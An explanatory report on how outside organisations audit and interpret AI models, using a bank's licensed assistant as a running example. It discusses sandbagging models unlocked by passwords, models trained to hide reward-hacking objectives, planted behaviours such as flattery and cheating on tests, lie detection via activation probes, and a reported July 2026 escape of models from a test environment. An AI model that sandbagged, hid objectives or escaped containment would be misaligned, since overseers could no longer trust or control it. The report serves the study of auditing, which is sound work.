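# Building or buying the capacity to audit and interpret AI models

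## What auditing and interpreting a model involves, and who does it

An audit of an AI model is a structured check of a developer's safety claims, models or practices against stated criteria, by someone entitled to report what they find. The developer is the company that trains the model. Auditors need access to the model, computing power to run it, people who know what to look for, and tools, mostly software. Few organisations outside the large developers have all of these, and many get what they lack from the company they are checking.

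Suppose a bank licenses an assistant from a developer and puts it on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts and loans. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or work. Its managers want to know whether the assistant will deceive their customers.

### From the bank's question to a report

"Deceive" is too vague a word to test, so the bank's staff first have to write down what would count as deception. The assistant might say that a loan has no early-repayment fee when the loan terms it was given list one. It might tell a customer that it has passed on a complaint when it has sent nothing. Writing such cases requires knowledge of both banking and how language models go wrong, and few people have both.

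A licensee normally has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs, but that is enough to begin testing. The testers give the assistant the same instructions and documents it has on the live website, play the part of customers, and run every scenario many times, because the assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators often skip this repetition. Eric Syphard heads AI at Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations leave out how much a model's responses vary.

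The bank needs a lot of computing power because testers must run many conversations to show that deception is rare. Suppose they run 3,000 and find no deception. By a statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of conversations, or one in 1,000 here. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, the test result is still compatible with about 100 deceived customers a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations with no deception.

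The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones, which is probably the weaker assumption. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings the testers tried. Models may also behave better when the input looks like a test.

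Somebody then has to grade the transcripts. Testers commonly have a second language model grade them first, then check a sample by hand. They also need software to run the scenarios, store the conversations and flag the suspicious ones.

All of this is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. If it finds twelve false statements about fees, the bank knows that the model makes such errors but not why. The model may have misread the loan terms, or its internal computations may have contained the right fee even though its answer gave another. The remedies differ, since the bank can rewrite a confusing document itself but only the developer can retrain the model. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might distinguish these causes. However, it requires white-box access, the ability to read and change the numbers inside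 the model, which a licensee does not have.

An audit starts from a claim, such as the developer telling its customers that it trained the model not to deceive users and that its own tests found almost no deception. An auditor would ask which version the developer tested, whether the tests counted failing to mention a fee as deception, as well as denying one, and whether anyone repeats the tests after an update. The bank's evaluation is part of the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes much the same approach, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees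 it.

The job ends with a report that gives the criteria, the version tested, the findings and the conditions under which they hold. These conditions matter more than for most products because developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The bank cannot finish this job alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model too. But an audit of the developer does not cover the instructions that the bank wrote for its assistant or the loan documents that it supplied.

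### What there is to look at inside a model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. They then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, and every customer's conversation uses the same set. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell only the use of the model, but anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. If the bank had built its assistant on an open-weight model, it could have inspected it without asking anyone.

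Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. When a customer types a question about a loan, the model turns the words into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. Each layer produces new lists, and the last layer yields the next word of the reply. Activations differ for each sentence, unlike the model's weights, which are the same for every customer. The computer normally discards the activations once the reply is out, so an investigator studying what happened inside the model during a particular false statement has to record them as the model runs or run the conversation again.

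A probe is a small classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, which researchers train on a model's outputs or activations to detect a property such as lying. They collect statements they know are honest and others they know are lies, record the activations for both, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest formula multiplies each activation by a separate number and adds the results into a score. Such a probe takes little enough computing power to run on every conversation the bank's assistant has. Its weakness is its training examples. If the lies were mostly about geography and the honest statements mostly about money, the probe may detect geography instead of lying. A probe trained on outright falsehoods may also miss an assistant that leaves out the fee.

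Researchers who use a probe must decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder lets them explore a model's activations without choosing a concept first. Single activations are hard to interpret because they rarely have one meaning. The same number may go up for loans, for French and for apologies. Researchers therefore train the autoencoder, a separate network, to reconstruct the activations as exactly as possible using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. They then read the passages that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "hidden cost". The reconstruction always loses some information, and the names are human guesses. If "hidden cost" were active while the assistant denied a fee, a careful investigator would treat that as a lead, and might turn the feature down and rerun the conversation to see whether the denial went away.

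### Who does the work

Developers' own teams have nearly everything an audit needs, including the weights, the training data, the checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the computers, and the colleagues who built the model. They could run a lying probe on the bank's twelve conversations in an afternoon. But they cannot supply an independent judgement, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also earns money by releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

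Several of the paper's authors work for outside evaluators, which test or audit a developer's models or practices independently, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes much of it. In its report on third-party assessments, the Forum insists that outsiders complement internal safety work and do not replace it. They can confirm that a developer's tests measure what they should, study the same question with different methods, and provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance in classified fields. The Forum and the paper's authors agree that few outside organisations can yet do this rigorously and securely.

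The best-known outside evaluators are small specialist groups, most of them non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave it their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developers also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. A good result on that test would only partly reassure the bank, because a model that does not plot against its developer may still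 mislead a borrower.

Transluce, another non-profit, comes closer to the bank's concern. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is marked). This is more of an audit than an evaluation because outsiders are checking the developer's tests. They are embedded evaluators because they work on the developer's premises and systems.

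These groups have skill and some independence from the developers, but the developer decides what they see and for how long. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. Under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss whatever went wrong while the developer was still training it or using it internally.

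Commercial firms vary much more. Goodfire specialises in interpretability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. This is closer to helping the developer understand its model than to auditing it. Vals AI runs benchmarks, which score models on standard sets of tasks without examining their internals. Its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists finance among its subjects. A bank can learn from such a score whether a model does financial work well, but it learns little about hidden fees. To investigate those, it would have to hire a contractor such as Booz Allen to test the bank's set-up, and the contractor would have the same black-box access as the bank unless the developer agreed to more.

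Government institutes have a standing that no private group has. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because most struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with new models. The institutes' pre-release tests also cover the developer's general model, so a bank would still have to test its own version.

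University researchers invent many of the methods that others use, and they can publish freely. They mostly work without non-public information, studying open-weight models or using the same interface as paying customers. It is easier to run many studies this way than with privileged access, but the researchers have to guess about the training and safeguards of closed models. They also tend to be frank about the limits of current methods. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems grow more complex.

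### Four ways to get a resource

An organisation can build and own a resource, as Vals AI does with many of its benchmarks, or buy it from an outside provider, as Booz Allen's clients do. It can also share resources with other organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia where no single auditor has enough expertise. An organisation can also get the resource from the developer it is auditing. ITPro reported that OpenAI will give its outside assessors checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and the use of monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

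Organisations can decide separately whether to build or buy each resource, and most do some of both. METR employs its own researchers and takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The bank could write its own scenarios, since it knows its loans best, pool them with other banks that license the same assistant, and pay a consultancy to run and grade them. For any work that involves activations, it would have to ask the developer or switch to an open-weight model.

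Until 2026, auditing and interpreting AI models was a concern for specialists. That July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By the end of September, the largest American developers had promised to work with outside evaluators, though no law yet required it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field of outside evaluators consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and Vals AI had about 30, up from eight at the start of the year.

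CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Experienced people take longer to find than money, and developers were already engaging those available. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would begin embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A bank seeking an outside audit that autumn would have been competing with developers for the same few teams.

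## What deeper access to a model adds to an audit

The bank in the earlier example can send its assistant questions and read the replies. The developer could show the bank much more, including the model's activations and training data. Developers are reluctant because deeper access can expose trade secrets and personal data. An organisation that plans to negotiate for this access, or to switch to an open-weight model to get it, needs to know what it would learn beyond what more questions could tell it.

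### Five levels of access

With outputs only, or black-box access, testers can already estimate how often the assistant denies a fee that the loan terms list.

Output probabilities show how close the model came to saying something else. Before writing each word, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software then picks one. Some interfaces return these probabilities, which lets testers calculate the chance of a particular false sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. They could measure this chance even if it were one in a million. With outputs only, they would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. The method works only for sentences that somebody has thought to check.

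Testers can use activations to investigate whether the model's computation contained the right fee when the model denied it, which they can't determine from the reply alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls such partial access to a model's internals "grey-box" and reserves "white-box" for full access.

Testers with access to a model's weights and the right to fine-tune them can find capabilities that no prompt has brought out. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, and Casper and colleagues point out that a small number of new examples can undo this. Fine-tuning may also reveal hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on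 a small, fixed set of prompts and completions brought out such behaviours without their usual triggers. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and the researchers have yet to compare the method with other ways of auditing. Testers with this level of access can also compute gradients, which measure how strongly each input or internal number influences the output. They do not need their own copy of the weights if the developer runs the work for them.

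Training data and internal documents help explain where a behaviour came from and what the developer knew about it. The bank's auditor might find sample dialogues in which a salesman dismisses questions about fees, or an internal pre-release test report that mentions the false denials. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, since none of this material is in the model. It does not depend on the other levels of access: a developer could open its files to an auditor who otherwise sees only outputs, and many open-weight models come without their training data.

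### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs cannot audit it rigorously. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that stands to gain from deeper access, so their premises deserve scrutiny.

A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers have to pick the inputs that seem relevant, and they will miss failures that only other inputs would reveal, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). The choice of inputs also affects the result, because a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The bank had the same problem with choosing inputs when it had to assume that its test conversations resembled the real ones.

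Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. If a bank's assistant refuses to reveal another customer's balance, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. The bank would want to know which before changing the filter. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because language models often give explanations that do not match the computation behind the answer. A developer who has only a list of bad answers can train the model on those examples, but the underlying fault may remain and produce other bad answers.

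Casper and colleagues also argue that deeper access eases these limits. Gradients let an auditor search for harmful inputs systematically instead of by trial and error. Interpretability may reveal flaws that could cause a failure nobody has triggered yet, fine-tuning brings out dormant abilities, and the developer's records help auditors choose their tests. The researchers conclude that auditors should get more access when the public wants more scrutiny, and should always report what access they had. They add that access does not guarantee rigour, since auditors with poor incentives can waste it.

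The case for using a model's weights to find attacks is weaker for language models than for image models. Gradient attacks dominate research on image models, where an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly. Words can't be adjusted that way, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor without access to the closed model's weights could do the same.

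Their interpretability example also has a problem. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservative and liberal users. If a classifier could not predict a user's politics from the model's activations, they write, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of replies. But a capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly carry some trace of it in its activations whether or not it panders, so the auditor would learn nothing from finding that trace.

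Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lets auditors test the outputs users receive and apply the same test to any model, however its developer built it. It also carries less risk of a leak for the developer than deeper access does. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access. Answering that requires giving auditors different kinds of access and comparing what they find.

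### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a secret into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send inputs and read outputs did not.

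This result favours deeper access, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because they were provided together. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, the paper's first author, later noted how well semantic search had done in the game. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning and needs the training data but no activations. Marks took its success as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. An auditor who can get either the weights or the training data, but not both, might therefore do better to ask for the data. However, the search was probably easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers had added documents about the behaviour to the training data.

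*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) separated the levels of access more clearly. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for instance by scoring badly on a test of dangerous skills. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic formed two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have distracting quirks, such as switching languages. The opposing team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

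For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, vary the prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they got two out of five right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Fine-tuning was more useful than this score suggests. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question, its full performance returned. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, even when they cannot tell whether there was any. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could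 be does not have to settle that question. The activation probes correctly pointed to deception in one model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

The game involved one team of auditors and very few models, and a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. Still, the game gives an idea of the labour involved. The auditors spent the equivalent of six weeks' full-time work by one person on five models, with far more access than any bank has, and were still wrong about three.

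### How far data can replace access

Auditors who cannot get more access may be able to get more data or computing power. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, data and computing power can substitute for one another. One of them also co-wrote the defence of black-box access as a minimum.

In each of their experiments, a probe performs the audit with fixed amounts of three resources: access to the model (ℓ), queries or transcripts (n), and probe parameters (p), which stand in for computing power. The researchers train probes for every combination on a grid and record the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), that any of their probe designs reaches. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score. If a curve runs from little access and much data to much access and little data, an auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access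 doesn't change the score.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the classifier treat two groups on average? | Does the answer that the auditor received belong to the auditor's own query? | Did the language model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Steps of access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
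| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and probe size | Access | The first hidden layer |

Access to a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, means access to its activations. The probes take activations from the layer nearest the output first, then from layers progressively closer to the input.

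In the fairness task, the auditor estimates the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction for person x and A is that person's group. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More access helps less because the gap is calculated entirely from the classifier's outputs, which queries already provide. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant quotes worse terms to women than to men would do better to spend its money on more queries than on deeper access.

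Goyal and colleagues score the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, this is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that always ranks lies above honest replies gets 1.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar but different input. Probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Extra data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per model. A plausible output doesn't reveal which input produced it, but the early activations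 still carry traces of that input. The results support Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who tamper with the answers. Such tampering is hard to catch even with access to every layer, which brought the average to only about 0.69.

In the lie-detection task, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) told the language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asked whether a statement was true. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each later one added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most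 0.035 when data were plentiful.

An auditor could use these figures in a negotiation. A developer that refuses to hand over a model's weights might agree to release the activations of one late layer, and for this task the auditor would lose very little. But the value of deeper access varies between models. With the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where more data could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the required level of access based on tests on Gemma would set it too low for Mistral.

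Even a detector that scores 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies but also flag 5% of honest replies. Suppose the bank's assistant deceives 100 of its 100,000 customers a month. The detector would catch 90 of these cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 50 flagged conversations would contain a lie.

The larger problem is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on three, including one in which a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training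 data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse when the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which leaves its own traces in the activations but is absent when an assistant glosses over a fee.

Researchers who plant lies in a model know which replies are lies. An auditor of a real model has no such labels and would have to train a probe on lies produced for that purpose, and these results give little reason to expect the probe to work on the model's other lies. Goyal and colleagues also measure computing power by the size of the probe, and their probes are small, so their finding that computing power hardly matters for lie detection does not apply to longer tests, automated searches for bad behaviour or fine-tuning a large model. Other methods might also get more out of the same access.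 The levels of access they compare stop at activations, so they leave out the fine-tuning that worked against sandbagging and the training data that may have decided the game of Marks and colleagues.

### Are interpretability tools worth the cost?

A linear probe costs little once the activations are available, but a sparse autoencoder costs much more because someone has to train and label one for the model being audited. Researchers have begun to ask whether sparse autoencoders give auditors anything they could not get from cheaper methods.

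In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, tested them as a way to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in a post on the forum LessWrong. The team tried its detectors on new data and on jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Detectors that used a single sparse autoencoder feature did worse. Those that used a handful of features came close to the probe on familiar data but fell behind on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, though it thought it could have found this by other means.

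The team moved on to other research but still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring failures that nobody understands. Other papers also found limits to the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper from the same year, found that they sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case in which they knew all the true features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

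Marks objected to part of DeepMind's reasoning. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of features might not produce a better detector than a probe, so the experiment was weak evidence about whether the features were meaningful. He agreed that people should expect less of interpretability as a whole when simple methods do well. He had never hoped for a complete account of a model's computations, and thought that if interpretability was going to be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already. He saw most of its value in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the behaviour. For example, a model that reports what it represents as true and one that reports what its listener believes give the same answer whenever the listener is right. The bank could face this problem if its assistant tends to agree with customers who think their loan has no fee.

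Unlike these detector experiments, *AuditBench* has an auditor search for something unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained in the behaviours with either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if one was right.

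With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. A second language model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In one, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, and in the other, the model writes the user's next message. None of the three requires access to the model's internals, so Sheshadri and colleagues count them as black-box tools, but a deployer's chat interface may not allow them. The bank could gain a good deal by asking its developer for this modest extra access.

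Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with these tools. One method, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3% because the model confessed to faults it did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

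Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall, but they helped in individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever particular laws came up. On an easily audited version, the agent noticed this in one of 16 attempts. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it saw that regulation and criticism of government were active topics, asked about them and succeeded in eight. Writing varied openings, however, worked in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. In other cases, the agent didn't use the evidence it had. The autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Using such a tool therefore also requires filtering its output and teaching a person or agent how to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may have less trouble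 with this.

Their comparison still leaves a doubt about what the successful tools had done. A tool that looks inside a model may appear to work when a good question would have brought out the same information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put this into a formula. Suppose that an auditor has a record of queries and replies (D) and the model's own explanation of its decisions (V), and has to predict its decision Y in a new case X. Adding the readout W of an interpretability tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

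√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how far W reduces the uncertainty about Y that remains after the auditor has taken D, V and X into account. If the model's explanation already gives away the rule, I is zero, and even an excellent tool adds nothing.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in each case. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a rule they did not follow. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved the auditor's accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse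 autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Gradients indicate which facts change the decision. The other readouts mostly reflect which facts the model has read, and the model reads all ten facts, including those that don't affect the decision.

The autoencoders in both experiments may have been at a disadvantage, because other researchers had trained them before the secrets were planted. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a dictionary of features built from several open-weight models, which lets an auditor separate the features a new model shares with the others from those peculiar to it. When the researchers planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the relevant feature ranked first among the peculiar ones in all six runs. In the runs where they also trained new conventional autoencoders for comparison,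 those did not rank it first. The result is encouraging, but the models were small and each secret was something no other model in the set had. A fault common to different developers' models, such as a tendency to flatter, might not stand out.

All these tests rely on planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a similar comparison of interpretability tools, warns that results can vary widely with how researchers trained the models, and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. If so, the tests overstate every tool's success rate, and the ranking of the tools could also change.

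For now, an organisation with a limited budget would do better to pay for varied, automated questioning than to train its own sparse autoencoders. If somebody has already published one for the model, as Goodfire has for Llama 3.3 70B, trying it costs much less and may suggest questions that nobody had thought to ask. One participant in the LessWrong discussion defended continued work on interpretability because questioning may stop working as models change. That is a fair reason to fund research, but *AuditBench* found that tools that use activations helped least on the models trained more strongly not to confess, where an auditor would need them most. *Pando* found that gradients did help when a model's explanations were false, so an auditor who expects to be misled has more reason to negotiate for access to gradients than for a sparse autoencoder.

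## Ways to work with model weights

White-box work requires a computer that holds the model's weights and runs the auditor's code on them. Whoever controls that computer can usually stop the work, and anyone holding secret weights has to guard them. The bank from the earlier example could download an open-weight model or send its experiments to a host that already runs one. To study the closed model behind its current assistant, it would have to work in a secure room or on protected hardware, or persuade the developer to hand over a copy.

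| Route | What the user can do | Who can stop the work | Who carries the security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | Run, inspect, alter and retrain it, within the licence | Nobody, once the user has the file | The user, but only for its own prompts and data |
| Send code to a host | Read and change activations in the models on offer | The host, or the company that controls access to the model | The user, because the host receives its prompts and code |
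| Use a secure room or protected hardware | Whatever the developer approves | The developer, and whoever rents the protected machine | Mainly the developer, whose weights are at stake |
| Receive a copy of closed weights | Run, inspect, alter and retrain it, within the contract | The developer, by contract | Both: the user guards the file, and the developer loses most if it leaks |

Downloading the weights gives users the most freedom, though a licence may limit what they do with the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as unrestricted, and Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted. Hardware is a greater obstacle for most universities, since the largest open-weight models need many processors just to load.

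### Running an experiment on someone else's computer

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own computers and runs researchers' experiments on them. Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free software library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together.

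One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with the unfinished sentence "The truth is the" as the prompt. The researcher wants to know what three activations in layer 16 do. She writes a few lines of code that name the model, set those activations to 10 at the last word of the prompt, and mark the model's output for saving. NNsight turns her code into a graph, a list of operations and the links between them, and sends it to NDIF with the prompt, so her own computer doesn't run the model.

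NDIF's server passes the request to the machines that hold the model. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine receives the whole request but manages only its share of the weights. The machines process the prompt normally as far as layer 16, overwrite the three activations and continue with the altered values, so the model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". One machine then collects the output and stores it for the researcher's computer to download. Any activation that the researcher did not mark for saving stays with the host.

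Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the graph formally. The model's computation is C = (V, A, E), where V is the values, A is the operations and E is the links between them. The experiment adds a smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of connections. Getters (G ⊆ V × A′) carry the model's values into the researcher's operations, and setters (S ⊆ V′ × A) carry the results back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use an activation from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run. A probe for lying needs only getters, because it reads activations without changing them. The bank's researchers would also need a setter to turn down a feature such as "hidden cost".

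These changes last for only one run, so many researchers can share a single loaded model without spending time loading it themselves. In the NDIF team's tests, remote runs were faster than runs on a dedicated machine for models with three billion weights or more.

This convenience means less privacy, because the host receives the prompt and the whole design of the experiment. An evaluator would be giving the host its secret test questions, and the bank would be giving it customers' conversations. Petals, another shared service, lets researchers keep their experimental code on their own computers. But it has to send activations back and forth each time they want to change something, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found it much slower than NDIF for such experiments.

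The host can also refuse access. NDIF decides which models to load and lets the company that released each model decide who may use it. Researchers get free access once they register for a key. *Remote Execution*, in the documentation for another software library, lmprobe, says that NDIF accepts only users based in the United States, so a European bank would want to check this before planning to use NDIF. An organisation that cannot accept these conditions can install NDIF's software on its own machines, since the code is public.

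NDIF offers no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could support the same system without releasing their weights, and Anthropic's researchers have long used an internal tool, Garçon, to inspect large models remotely. But a developer offering a closed model would need stricter rules than NDIF's. NDIF lets researchers choose what to save and work with a copy of the model's weights, which does no harm because anyone can download them. The developer of a closed model would have to check what each experiment returned, since a user might otherwise copy out the weights piece by piece.

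### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Researchers who work only with open-weight models do not have to negotiate with developers. The argument that they lose little by not studying closed models has three premises: open-weight models resemble closed ones, findings about one model hold for others, and open-weight models are only a few months behind.

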